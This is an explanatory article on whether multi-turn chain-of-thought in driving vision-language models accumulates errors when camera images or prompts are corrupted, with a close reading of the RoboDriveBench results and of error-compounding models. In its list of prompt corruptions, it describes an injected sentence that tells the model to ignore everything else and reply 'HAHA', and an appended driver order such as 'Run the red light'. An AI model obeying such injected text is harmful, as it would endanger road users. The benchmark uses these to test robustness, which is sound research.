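# Error accumulation in multi-turn chain-of-thought reasoning when inputs are corrupted

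## What is multi-turn chain-of-thought, and how do its inputs get corrupted?

Multi-turn chain-of-thought is a method in which an AI model reaches a decision through a series of prompts, with its earlier answers available at each step. A driving system may first describe the road, then work out which objects on it matter, and only then choose a path. Splitting up the work can make a hard decision easier, and it leaves a written record that an engineer can inspect. But if fog hides part of the camera image or a fault garbles the prompt, the model may make a mistake in an early answer, and that mistake becomes part of the input to every later answer. Researchers disagree about how much harm this adds to the harm caused directly by the corrupted input.

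### From images to written reasoning

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the usual design, which *AutoTrust* (2024), a benchmark for driving VLMs, describes, a vision encoder converts patches of the image into tokens, and the system aligns these with the text tokens so the language model can use them. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the context, which is everything that came before it, including the model's own earlier answers. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that also outputs actions, such as a path for a car to follow.

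Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. To the question whether to brake, a model can simply answer "yes", or it can first write that there is a car ahead, that its brake lights are on and that the gap is closing. In a single pass, all of this comes out in response to one prompt. In the multi-turn form, a designer has divided the problem into questions beforehand, and software puts them to the model one at a time. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn work with text models, write the material available at turn t as a history,

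h_t = (q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, …, q_t),

where each q is a query and each r a response. The model produces r_t from h_t, and r_t then joins the history for the following turn. A single-turn exchange is the case in which the history holds one query and nothing else.

Single-pass and multi-turn reasoning differ less than the notation suggests. In a single pass, each new token also depends on the earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect the rest. In the multi-turn form, the model must give a complete answer to each question before the next one arrives. The designer also decides whether to send the image again with each question and which earlier answers to include, and those choices determine how an error can spread.

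Some commercial driving models now write out their reasoning, though mostly not through a series of prompts. NVIDIA (2026) launched its Alpamayo family of reasoning VLAs in January, naming JLR, Lucid and Uber in the announcement, and in August released a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use. This model can return a path, a written account of causes and a short statement of intent such as "yield". One component interprets the video, text and past motion, and according to NVIDIA a second converts the resulting internal representation into a path, with no round of questions in between. The large model is for development work in the cloud. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes a version small enough for the car's own computer, which writes out reasoning only when needed and gets from image to path in 160 to 190 milliseconds.

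Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, pairs a component for quick reactions with a VLM for complex scenes, as its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes. Waymo's slides from 2026 list rationales among the VLM's outputs. The nearest counterpart in medicine is consultation by chat. The revised survey by Li and colleagues, which covers papers up to April 2026, treats healthcare as one of the main fields of multi-turn research, but only for text-only models.

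### DriveVLM's sequence of prompts

*DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024), an older system, is the clearest example of multi-turn chain-of-thought with images. It divides the driving decision into three stages that roughly match the perception, prediction and planning of a conventional self-driving system.

The first step is scene description. The model outputs the weather, time of day, road type and lane conditions, then lists the critical objects, which are those most likely to affect the current situation. It gives each object a category and an approximate box on the image. This list is already far more selective than that of a conventional detector, which tries to include everything within range.

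In scene analysis, the model describes each critical object's fixed attributes (such as a truck's oversized cargo), its motion, and any particular behaviour (such as a police officer's gesture). It uses these to predict how each object will affect the vehicle, and it writes a summary of the scene.

To plan, the model combines that summary with the route and the vehicle's position and speed. It first picks a sequence of "meta-actions" from 17 categories, such as "slow down rapidly" and "change lane to the left". It then expands them into a decision with an action, a subject and a duration, and finally writes waypoints, the coordinates of the path at fixed intervals. It generates the waypoints, too, as language tokens, one after another.

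Tian and colleagues also put a hybrid version on a production car. The VLM generated a path at low frequency, taking 410 milliseconds on average, and a conventional planner refined it at high frequency.

Much of the later argument about error accumulation concerns a reconstruction of DriveVLM, whose code is not public. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the system from its description to test it on RoboDriveBench, their benchmark of corrupted driving scenes. In the rebuilt version, the analysis and planning turns receive the images again along with the earlier answers. Liao and colleagues also rebuilt OpenEMMA, which handles the image differently. Three separate prompts, each with the front camera image, ask for a description of the scene, the vehicle's intended manoeuvre and the major objects. The last prompt asks for future speed and curvature (how sharply the path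 bends), but it contains only the three text answers and the vehicle's past motion, without the image.

### A braking car in fog

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, give a simple case of what can go wrong. A car drives through morning fog behind another vehicle, which brakes. A model that keeps track of the vehicle ahead explains that it is slowing down for it. A model that loses the cue may instead write that the road ahead is clear, and its path will follow suit. They had in mind Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA that produces its explanation and its path together. Spread over the three turns of the rebuilt DriveVLM, the same scene might run like this (the answers are illustrative, not recorded output):

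| Turn | What the model receives | Answer if it finds the car | Answer if it misses the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description | Four foggy frames: the current one and three earlier ones | Fog, daytime, urban road. Critical object: car ahead in the same lane | Fog, daytime, urban road. Critical objects: none |
| Scene analysis | The same frames, the vehicle's recent path, the description and the object list | The car ahead is braking and the gap is closing | The road ahead is clear |
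| Planning | The same frames and recent path, the description, the object list and the analysis | "Slow down rapidly", with waypoints that draw closer together | "Go straight at a constant speed", with evenly spaced waypoints |

The first error can occur at any turn. The model may list the car correctly but fail, in the analysis, to notice that it is braking, which requires comparing frames and perhaps seeing a pair of dim red lights. Or it may get both right and choose a gentle "slow down" when the situation calls for a rapid one. An error in the object list can affect both the analysis and the plan, but a planning error can't affect later turns because planning comes last.

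The mistaken answer has the same form as a correct one. Tian and colleagues publish an annotated example of a snow-covered road with no critical objects, where the right action is to go straight slowly. "Critical objects: none" can therefore be correct in bad weather, and software that checked only whether each answer was well formed would accept the mistaken one.

The planning turn in the right-hand column still receives the four frames. A car may be visible enough in them to notice, but the text in the context describes an empty road. An answer's grounding is the degree to which it rests on what the image shows, and a well-grounded answer here would have to contradict two earlier ones. This conflict cannot arise at the last step in OpenEMMA because that step receives no image.

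### Kinds of corruption, and how far they reach

Input corruption is any degradation of what the model receives. Sensor corruption affects camera images or other sensor readings. Liao and colleagues simulate six types: fog, snow, rain, motion blur, excessive brightness and darkness, each at three levels of severity. They apply software filters to existing recordings of city driving. For every type except darkness, they also make a matching change to the lidar data. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it does not depend on daylight. Priyadershi and Frtunikj add random pixel noise of the kind cameras produce in poor light. They also tie their fog levels to visibility, with about 500 metres for light haze and 100 metres for dense fog.

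Liao and colleagues define five types of prompt corruption, which affects the text input. Bit errors insert, delete or reorder single characters, and transmission corruption removes whole words, as a lost data packet might. Command overwrite appends an order from the driver, which may be harmless ("Speed up") or dangerous ("Run the red light"). Conversational interference appends cabin talk not meant as an instruction, such as a passenger wondering whether a sign read 60 or 80. A malicious attack inserts a sentence telling the model to ignore everything else and reply "HAHA". The first two types damage the question, while the other three leave it intact but add competing text.

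How many turns a corruption reaches depends mostly on where it occurs. In the rebuilt DriveVLM, every prompt includes the same four frames, so even a brief sensor fault, such as glare in one frame, reaches all three turns directly. In OpenEMMA, fog reaches the three descriptive prompts directly but affects the final prediction only through the answers to those prompts.

When a prompt is corrupted, the position of the damaged text determines which turns it affects. Damage to a standing instruction that accompanies every prompt affects every turn. A corrupted driver's command at the end of the planning question affects only planning. At the end of the first question, the same command directly affects the scene description and can also affect later turns, because the rebuilt DriveVLM keeps earlier questions as well as earlier answers in the context. Only damage to the last question is therefore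 confined to a single turn, unless the designer strips the earlier questions out.

### Propagation, accumulation and amplification

Liao and colleagues write that multi-turn dialogue "may accumulate errors in corrupted scenarios, amplifying misinterpretations", and elsewhere that errors "propagate" through the reasoning. This wording could mean any of three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

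Propagation means that an early error is carried into later steps. The evidence for it is a trace in which the object list omits the car, the analysis calls the road clear, and the plan therefore holds its speed. An experimenter can get stronger evidence by inserting "critical objects: none" into the context beside an image that clearly shows the car, then checking whether the later answers adopt it. Propagation does not by itself make the outcome worse. If the fog is so thick that the model would have missed the car at the planning turn anyway, the false object list does no harm.

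Errors accumulate over a series of steps because each added step is another chance for an error. If each step goes wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a series of three contains at least one error in 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of runs. Errors can accumulate even when no step influences another. For example, none of OpenEMMA's three descriptive prompts contains the answers to the other two, so errors can accumulate across them but cannot propagate from one to the next. To show accumulation, a researcher has to measure errors at each step and compare series of different lengths on the same inputs.

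Amplification, the strongest claim, is that an early error makes later errors likelier or larger than the corrupted input alone would. Testing this requires changing only the early error while keeping the fog the same. One could run the planning turn twice on the same foggy frames, once with the model's mistaken object list and once with the list deleted, and check whether the plans are worse with the list. Replacing the mistaken list with a correct one is also informative, but it gives the model information that the fog had hidden, so any improvement may not come only from removing the error. Observing that runs with a bad description tend to end in a bad plan is insufficient evidence, because dense fog makes both tasks harder and would produce that pattern even if the model ignored its earlier answers.

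Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Hallucination snowballing occurs when a model treats a false statement about an image as fact in later turns and builds on it.

### Losing more and still doing better

Relative degradation is the loss under corruption as a share of performance on clean input. Absolute performance under corruption is simply how well the system does with the corrupted input. The two can point in opposite directions, as a pair of invented systems shows:

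- Direct answering: 60% correct on clean images, 54% in fog, a relative loss of 10%.
- Reasoning in steps: 80% correct on clean images, 64% in fog, a relative loss of 20%.

In fog, reasoning in steps loses twice as large a share of its accuracy as the other system does, but it is still more accurate, at 64% versus 54%. An engineer choosing between the two would compare those accuracies. The relative losses matter more to someone who wants to know whether the steps themselves are fragile.

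Driving studies often report trajectory error, the distance between the path a model predicts and the path actually driven. Liao and colleagues use a relative measure called MCL2, which is the average error under corruption divided by the average error on clean input, multiplied by one plus the share of invalid outputs. If the average error rises from 0.50 to 0.60 metres and a tenth of the outputs are invalid, the score is 1.2 × 1.1, or 132%. A system whose error rises from 1.00 to 1.10 metres with no invalid outputs gets a better score, 110%, even though its predicted paths under corruption are much further off.

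Trajectory error also has a limitation when the fog is artificial, because the reference path comes from a driver who never saw the fog. A model that slows down because visibility is poor deviates from that path and scores worse. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that part of a moderate rise in error may come from such caution.

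## Where does the claim come from, and do its own numbers support it?

The claim that multi-turn reasoning accumulates errors when its inputs are corrupted comes from the RoboDriveVLM paper, which Liao and colleagues released in December 2025. The same concern was raised earlier about conventional self-driving systems, where each module's errors carry over into the next. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) list avoiding this accumulation as an advantage of networks that learn to plan a path directly from sensor data. A model that answers a series of prompts also passes its output from one step to the next, but as text, so it is natural to suspect that its errors accumulate too.

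Liao and colleagues cite error accumulation twice. Discussing degraded sensor data, they write that DriveVLM and OpenEMMA do worse than the other VLM-based systems because these two rely on chain-of-thought, in which errors "may" accumulate. Discussing damaged prompts, they drop the "may" and write that reasoning over long dialogues "leads to error accumulation". Priyadershi and Frtunikj cite the paper among related work but mention only its finding that such models are fragile to prompt attacks.

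### The benchmark and its two scores

Each of RoboDriveBench's 11 corruptions covers 5,689 frames from 250 driving scenarios in nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. At every frame, the system predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. Liao and colleagues compute the average trajectory error and the collision rate, the percentage of predicted paths on which the car would hit something. For sensor corruption, they average the results over the three severity levels.

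Liao and colleagues compare seven systems. UniAD and VAD are driving networks that use no language model. DriveVLM and OpenEMMA are the two rebuilt step-by-step systems. The other three are versions of RoboDriveVLM, which answers in what they call a short dialogue. The first version uses only cameras, the second adds lidar and radar, and the third also adapts to the corruption before the test. The camera-only version is the fairest comparison for the step-by-step systems, because they have no lidar or radar either.

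MCL2, their relative measure of trajectory error, has a counterpart for collisions, MCC. With E for the average trajectory error, C for the collision rate, and N_invalid for the number of outputs, out of N, that contain no usable path:

MCL2 = (E_corrupted / E_clean) × (1 + N_invalid / N)

MCC = (C_corrupted / C_clean) × (1 + N_invalid / N)

A score of 100% means no loss. The second factor accounts for invalid outputs, such as a reply of "HAHA", which have no trajectory error to measure. The penalty is fairly mild, since even a system that failed on almost every frame would only have its score doubled. Under the malicious attack, the camera-only RoboDriveVLM's trajectory error rises only from 0.43 to 0.44 metres, but 2,784 of its 5,689 outputs are invalid, and its MCL2 is 153%. Producing no path on about half of the frames therefore raises the score about as much as a 50% increase in trajectory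 error would.

The averages also exclude invalid outputs, so if those came from the hardest frames, the remaining results look better than they should. Liao and colleagues give this as the reason DriveVLM's MCC falls to 83% under the malicious attack, a drop that would otherwise suggest the attack made the model safer.

### Degraded sensors

Averaging the published results over the six types of sensor corruption gives the following:

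| | DriveVLM (rebuilt) | OpenEMMA (rebuilt) | RoboDriveVLM, camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory error, clean | 0.69 m | 0.95 m | 0.43 m |
| Trajectory error, corrupted | 0.81 m | 1.09 m | 0.56 m |
| Increase | 0.12 m | 0.14 m | 0.13 m |
| Mean MCL2 | 117% | 115% | 131% |
| Collision rate, clean | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.18% |
| Collision rate, corrupted | 0.45% | 0.56% | 0.25% |
| Mean MCC | 157% | 96% | 137% |

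The results for relative trajectory error go against the claim. The short-dialogue model loses 31%, while the two step-by-step systems lose 17% and 15%. Snow is the only one of the six corruptions that reverses this order. DriveVLM and OpenEMMA have the weaker MCL2 only when compared with the versions of RoboDriveVLM that use lidar and radar (111% without the adaptation), which can fall back on those sensors.

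In metres, though, corruption increases the three systems' errors by almost exactly the same amount, so the scores don't show that reasoning in steps protects a model. If corruption added 0.13 metres to each system's error, the scores would be 119%, 114% and 130%, very close to what Liao and colleagues measured. The ranking by MCL2 therefore mostly reflects how accurate each system was before corruption. In absolute terms, the camera-only RoboDriveVLM has the lowest trajectory error of the three under every sensor corruption and at every severity.

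The breakdown by severity is better evidence on amplification. DriveVLM, which reasons step by step, does not fall further behind the camera-only RoboDriveVLM, which uses a short dialogue, as the images deteriorate. One might expect it to if early misreadings made later answers worse. At the mildest level, the average error of both models rises by about 0.07 metres. At the most severe level, it rises by about 0.18 metres for DriveVLM and 0.21 for RoboDriveVLM. In severe darkness, RoboDriveVLM's error more than doubles, from 0.43 to 0.89 metres, while DriveVLM's rises from 0.69 to 0.94.

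OpenEMMA's results are odd in a different way. Its error rises by about 0.13 metres under the mildest corruption, then stays between 1.07 and 1.11 metres for every sensor fault at every severity. Its averages for the five prompt corruptions lie in almost the same range. If the error accumulated from corrupted input, it should depend at least a little on how corrupted the input is. The uniform jump may have another cause, such as some other difference between the clean run and the corrupted ones.

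Of the sensor results, those for collisions support the claim best. DriveVLM's mean MCC is 157%, against 137% for the camera-only RoboDriveVLM, and it does worse on five of the six corruptions (all except fog). It also has the higher collision rate throughout. But there are few collisions. If the rates are shares of the 5,689 predictions, DriveVLM goes from about 16 collisions per run to about 26, and the camera-only model from about 10 to 14. A few difficult frames could produce a gap that size.

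OpenEMMA shows no rise in collisions, which Liao and colleagues attribute to its high collision rate on clean input. The two systems that use no dialogue have the largest relative rises, with an MCC, averaged over the six corruptions, of 499% for UniAD and 236% for VAD. UniAD's ratio is especially volatile because its clean rate is only 0.13%, but the comparison at least shows that a system can become much less safe under corruption without producing any intermediate answers.

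### How much of the score depends on the images?

nuScenes is a weak test of what happens when a driving system cannot see well. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of the data consists of driving straight ahead. A rule that continues straight at the current speed has an average error of 0.83 metres. A small network that receives the car's speed, acceleration, heading change and driving command, and no images, gets down to 0.35 metres.

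These errors should be roughly comparable with those in RoboDriveBench, since both papers give the same clean errors for UniAD and VAD, 0.66 and 0.72 metres. Their collision rates don't match, so only the trajectory errors can be compared. By this comparison, the rebuilt OpenEMMA does worse on clean images than the rule of driving straight on, and the rebuilt DriveVLM does about as well as that rule on corrupted images, so neither is a strong example of reasoning about a road scene.

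Li, Yu and colleagues also corrupted the inputs of a version of VAD that uses the car's speed when planning. Fog raised its average error from 0.37 to 0.45 metres, and replacing every image with a blank one raised it to 0.46. Halving the speed it was given raised the error to 3.19 metres. Both rebuilt step-by-step systems also receive the car's recent motion as text. DriveVLM receives past positions, and OpenEMMA receives past speed and curvature. Either could therefore badly misdescribe a foggy street and still predict a good path if the street is straight, because the car will probably carry on as before. Song and colleagues found a similar dependence in driving models they trained on another dataset. Removing the written reasoning changed the planning scores much less than removing the motion and route information.

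Collision rates may be more informative than trajectory error. Baidu's *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) cut the average trajectory error by about 20% with a model that uses no cameras or lidar, but systems that perceive their surroundings still avoided collisions better. This is a modest reason to take DriveVLM's higher MCC more seriously than its lower MCL2. The reason is not stronger because, in the experiments by Li, Yu and colleagues, VAD's collision rate fell slightly in fog and rose clearly only when the images were blank.

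Researchers have partly moved on from this test. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) reports that nuScenes has drawn sustained criticism for leaking the true speed to models, and that from 2025 NAVSIM replaced it as the standard for scoring predicted paths against recorded drives. NAVSIM's score combines several aspects of driving instead of relying on distance from the recorded path.

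### Damaged prompts

Prompt corruption produces much larger effects, and they point in both directions. These are the MCL2 scores, with the number of invalid outputs in brackets:

| | DriveVLM (rebuilt) | OpenEMMA (rebuilt) | RoboDriveVLM, camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit errors | 264% (19) | 114% (58) | 103% (0) |
| Missing words | 116% (7) | 112% (51) | 451% (0) |
| Command overwrite | 100% (5) | 114% (37) | 116% (1) |
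| Cabin talk | 104% (101) | 167% (2,919) | 112% (7) |
| Malicious attack | 148% (673) | 164% (2,490) | 153% (2,784) |

The first row contains the strongest evidence for the claim. Random changes to characters in the prompt raise DriveVLM's average error to 1.83 metres and double its collision rate, but barely affect the short-dialogue model. Liao and colleagues attribute this to damaged characters distorting the intermediate answers. Their text mistakenly says that DriveVLM's trajectory error rises from 0.29 to 1.83, which would be more than a sixfold increase. In the results table, 0.29 is its clean collision rate in per cent, and its clean trajectory error is 0.69 metres, so the error rises to about two and a half times its clean value. Dividing 1.83 by 0.69 gives 265%, which matches the published score, so the mistake seems to be confined to that sentence.

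If a chain of answers were enough to magnify bit errors, OpenEMMA should suffer too, but its score with bit errors is 114%, the same as in fog. The cause may be particular to DriveVLM. One possible cause is that its last prompt keeps the earlier questions in the context, so the model can process one damaged question several times. This harm would come from the long prompt and could occur even if every intermediate answer were correct.

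Another possibility is that the changed characters include digits in the car's past positions. The timing of the error fits this reasonably well. DriveVLM's error is already 1.21 metres at one second, against 0.34 on clean input, whereas in severe darkness it is 0.43 at one second and most of the increase comes later. A garbled position or speed would send the path wrong at once on almost any road, while a misjudged scene would do so only in some cases, for instance if the model brakes hard for no reason. The published description, random edits within the prompt string, does not make clear whether the numbers could be changed. This explanation also does not account for why OpenEMMA, which is given a record of past speeds, was unharmed.

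The pattern reverses when words are missing. The camera-only RoboDriveVLM's error rises from 0.43 to 1.92 metres, and its collision rate reaches about six times the clean level. This is the only one of the 11 corruptions under which it is less accurate than both step-by-step systems. Liao and colleagues explain that in a short dialogue, losing a few critical words can change the meaning of the whole prompt. This suggests that a longer dialogue has some redundancy, because if a word disappears from one question, the other questions and answers may still make the task clear. Liao and colleagues make nearly the same argument about the malicious attack, where DriveVLM gives 673 invalid outputs, compared with well over 2,000 for the other two. They credit its long dialogue with diluting a single inserted sentence over several turns.

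That explanation has the same problem as the one for bit errors, since OpenEMMA also uses several prompts and gives 2,490 invalid outputs. Under cabin talk, more than half of OpenEMMA's outputs are also invalid, while DriveVLM has only 101 invalid outputs. Liao and colleagues attribute OpenEMMA's failures to a lack of explicit task instructions in its prompts. They may well be right, but prompt wording is unrelated to the number of turns.

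Averaged over the five rows, the short-dialogue model comes last at 187%, with DriveVLM at 146% and OpenEMMA at 134%. These averages are not very informative, because one severe failure dominates the results for each of the first two models. Without missing words for the short-dialogue model and bit errors for DriveVLM, their averages fall to 121% and 117%. A theory of error accumulation explains only DriveVLM's failure on bit errors.

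### Differences other than the number of turns

Liao and colleagues did control for some differences between the systems by building DriveVLM, OpenEMMA and RoboDriveVLM on the same VLM, LLaVA-Interleave, and fine-tuning them (training them further on driving examples) with the same method and settings. This removes the most obvious objection, that one system had a better underlying model.

Much else still varies, including the images, the motion history and the form of the output. OpenEMMA, for example, predicts speeds and curvatures, and a formula then adds up small movements to work out the path. A small mistake in predicted speed therefore causes an error in the path that grows with distance travelled, whatever the model wrote about the scene. The systems' errors on clean inputs also differ widely, which is enough to reorder the relative scores, as the sensor results show.

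nuScenes has no reference answers for scene description or scene analysis, so Liao and colleagues fine-tuned both rebuilt step-by-step systems only on their final step. The systems were therefore never trained to give the earlier answers in this setting. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, trained the original DriveVLM on annotated descriptions and analyses from their own dataset. They report an error of 0.44 metres on clean inputs, or 0.40 with a separate 3D object detector; the rebuilt version's error is 0.69. If the rebuilt system's descriptions are often poor even on clean inputs, its weaknesses under corruption may tell us more about untrained intermediate steps than about intermediate steps in general. Without reference answers, there is also no standard for counting how often the scene description was wrong, or for checking whether a wrong description preceded a wrong path.

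The most needed comparison is between a system with its intermediate turns and the same system without them. Both original teams made a similar comparison on ordinary images. Tian and colleagues found an average error of 0.49 metres when they asked for the plan alone and 0.44 metres when they added the analysis of critical objects, with almost no change in collisions.

Xing, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *OpenEMMA*, ran three VLMs with and without the reasoning prompts, on 150 nuScenes scenes and without any fine-tuning for driving:

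| Model | Average error, direct | Average error, with reasoning | Failures, direct | Failures, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 3.24 m | 2.98 m | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 3.00 m | 2.92 m | 23.9% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 2.46 m | 2.81 m | 24.0% | 16.1% |

A failure here is a path more than 10 metres off within the first second. Xing and colleagues conclude that reasoning consistently helps, but these figures don't support that, because only Llama improves on both measures. They attribute Qwen2-VL's higher error to difficult cases in which the direct version fails but the reasoning version produces a path, which then counts towards its average. As with RoboDriveBench's invalid outputs, this can make either approach look better depending on which column one reads.

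Liao and colleagues had the corrupted images and prompts, but they did not run the rebuilt DriveVLM with its planning question alone, or alter its early answers to see whether the path changed. Their results show that two step-by-step systems lose accuracy under corruption, as do the comparison systems, and that one of the two is very sensitive to garbled characters. They propose error accumulation as the explanation, but their experiments do not separate its effect from those of other differences between the systems.

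## When do small errors compound over many steps?

The RoboDriveVLM paper did not count errors at each turn, so its claim of error accumulation relies on the general argument that if every step can go wrong, a longer series of steps fails more often. The simplest mathematical form of this argument depends on two assumptions that are often false. Researchers have tested the argument most carefully on text tasks, where they can control exactly what a model's history contains.

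### The product rule

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened at the other steps, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of success over n steps is then

P(success) = p^n

Over five turns, a per-turn accuracy of 0.98 gives 0.904, and 0.90 gives 0.590. Solving for n gives the horizon, the task length at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

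For a success rate of one half, the horizon is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 34 at 0.98 and 69 at 0.99. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 therefore doubles the horizon, though a test of single steps would barely tell the two models apart. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress.

The rule also predicts that corrupted images reduce accuracy by a larger proportion over a series of turns than in a single turn. If fog lowers accuracy at each turn from 0.98 to 0.90, a single turn loses 8% of its accuracy, while a series of five loses 35%, falling from 0.904 to 0.590. A step-by-step system could therefore lose a larger share of its accuracy than a model that answers the whole question at once, even if early errors did not make later ones more likely. It could still be the more accurate of the two in fog, since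 the other model may be right less than 59% of the time.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the argument well known in a debate at New York University in March 2023, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive models write one token at a time.) A year later, in *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) wrote the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His argument assumes that errors are independent, that they are equally likely at every step, and that the model never recovers from one. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called independence "a very strong assumption".

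Small differences still multiply quickly in current models. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), a test of long tasks in a computer terminal, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. They passed six segments in a row in 47% and 16% of runs, respectively. These figures do not test whether errors are independent, because each segment's pass rate counts only the runs that reached it, and such rates multiply to the overall share even if the errors are related.

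### Letting the model recover

The simplest way to drop the second assumption is to let a run move in both directions between a correct and a wrong state. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a two-state model of this kind as the main rival to LeCun's formula. At each turn, a correct run goes wrong with probability e, and a wrong run returns to the correct state with probability r. The share of runs in the wrong state at turn t is

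w_t = w_(t−1) × (1 − r) + (1 − w_(t−1)) × e

If all runs start out correct, this works out to

w_t = e / (e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)^t]

As t grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the share settles at e/(e + r). With an error rate of 0.10:

| Recovery rate r | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 10.0% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
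| 0.5 | 10.0% | 15.6% | 16.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

A recovery rate of 0.05 has little effect over three turns, the number of turns in the rebuilt DriveVLM's series. At a rate of 0.5, the share of wrong runs almost stops growing after the third turn.

Even if a model can recover from errors, its chance of making none in n steps is still (1 − e)^n. That is the right measure for a mathematical proof, which fails if one line is false. A driving model only needs its final plan to be right, and it can still produce a good plan after a poor description if it corrects the mistake in time.

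The size of r depends partly on whether anything outside the model can expose the error. Miranda's example of a system with recovery pairs a model with a proof checker, which rejects invalid steps so the model can try again. No comparable checker exists for a description of a foggy road. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, concludes that self-correction based only on a model's own judgement does not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes makes it worse. In the two-state model, this kind of self-review can raise e as well as r.

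Evidence also suggests that r falls the longer an error lasts. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tracked 18 models through multi-turn dialogues about videos. After one wrong turn, models dropped the wrong answer at the next turn 61.5% of the time. This rate fell to 44.4% after two wrong turns in a row, 32.9% after three, and 23.5% after four or more. Some of this decline reflects the difficulty of the questions rather than a tendency to repeat earlier answers, because hard questions produce long runs of wrong answers even without that tendency.

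Even taken at face value, these rates make only a modest difference over a short series. With e = 0.10, and counting each dropped answer as a return to the correct one, they put 16% of runs in the wrong state at turn five, compared with 14% for a constant recovery rate of 61.5%. Recovery may be less likely in driving than these rates suggest, because the rebuilt DriveVLM sends the same four frames at every turn, so the model gets no new evidence that could help it correct an error.

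### One fogged object, five errors

It is hard to assume that errors are independent when every turn uses the same degraded image. Suppose each of five turns has a 10% error rate, and errors occur only when fog hides the car ahead. In the extreme case, the car is either visible at all five turns or hidden at all five, so 90% of runs succeed, compared with the 59% (0.9⁵) expected if errors were independent.

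Real scenes would fall somewhere in between. Imagine that a fifth of them are in dense fog, where the model is right 58% of the time at each turn, and the rest are in light haze, where it is right 98% of the time. The average is still 90%. If errors within a scene are independent, the success rate over five turns is

0.2 × 0.58⁵ + 0.8 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.74

When scenes vary in difficulty, raising a benchmark's average accuracy per turn to the power of the number of turns will tend to overstate how much accuracy is lost. For five turns, if p is the accuracy per turn on a given scene, the average of p⁵ across scenes is never below the fifth power of the average p.

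Errors at different turns can be strongly correlated without any amplification. In the same invented scenes, no answer affects another, but the chance of an error at the second turn is about 36% after an error at the first, against about 7% after a correct first answer.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the product rule on different grounds. Drawing together earlier studies, they argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens in a text depend on distant context, and that reliability rests mainly on these key tokens. They write

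P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and the rest.

Concentrating the errors on a few tokens doesn't by itself make a flawless text more likely. A hundred tokens with a 1% error rate give a 37% chance of a flawless text. If the same expected number of errors falls on nine key tokens, each has an error rate of about 11%, and the chance is 35%. Arbuzov and colleagues are optimistic about long texts because their model also assumes that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the text, perhaps up to a fixed limit. They offer this assumption as a hypothesis and say that nobody has yet measured all the quantities together on one benchmark.

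Their distinction fits a driving dialogue fairly well. A longer account of the weather adds words but few chances for a serious mistake, while omitting a car from the list of critical objects may determine everything that follows. Arbuzov and colleagues say that after a key error, the text stays fluent and consistent with the wrong commitment.

### Errors that breed errors

Both changes so far mostly soften the product rule. It can also be too lenient, if an error makes later ones likelier. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the error rate at step t rises with the errors expected before it:

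q_t ≈ q_clean + c × (q_1 + … + q_(t−1))

Here q_clean is the error rate when all earlier steps are correct, and c is the strength of the influence. If q_clean is the same at every step, the formula becomes q_t ≈ q_clean × (1 + c)^(t−1). With q_clean = 0.10 and c = 0.2, the error rate roughly doubles, to 21%, by the fifth step. It would exceed 100% by the fourteenth, so the formula can apply only to the early steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* presents the formula as a qualitative sketch and does not estimate c from data.

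This kind of influence begins only after the first error enters the context, so it cannot affect the chance of a flawless run. A study that records only whether a run was perfect will miss it, which is why Sinha and colleagues score each update separately from the total it builds on.

The task is to keep a running sum. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their values and adds them to the total. The dictionary and the words give the model all the knowledge and the plan it needs, so it only has to carry out the steps. In the basic version, the model receives one word per turn and must reply with the new total and no written reasoning.

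A turn counts as accurate if the model updates the total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. Suppose the total should be 47 but the model has written 57, and the next word is worth −64. An answer of −7 counts as accurate because 57 − 64 = −7, even though the correct total is −17. This scoring separates new errors from those carried forward from earlier turns.

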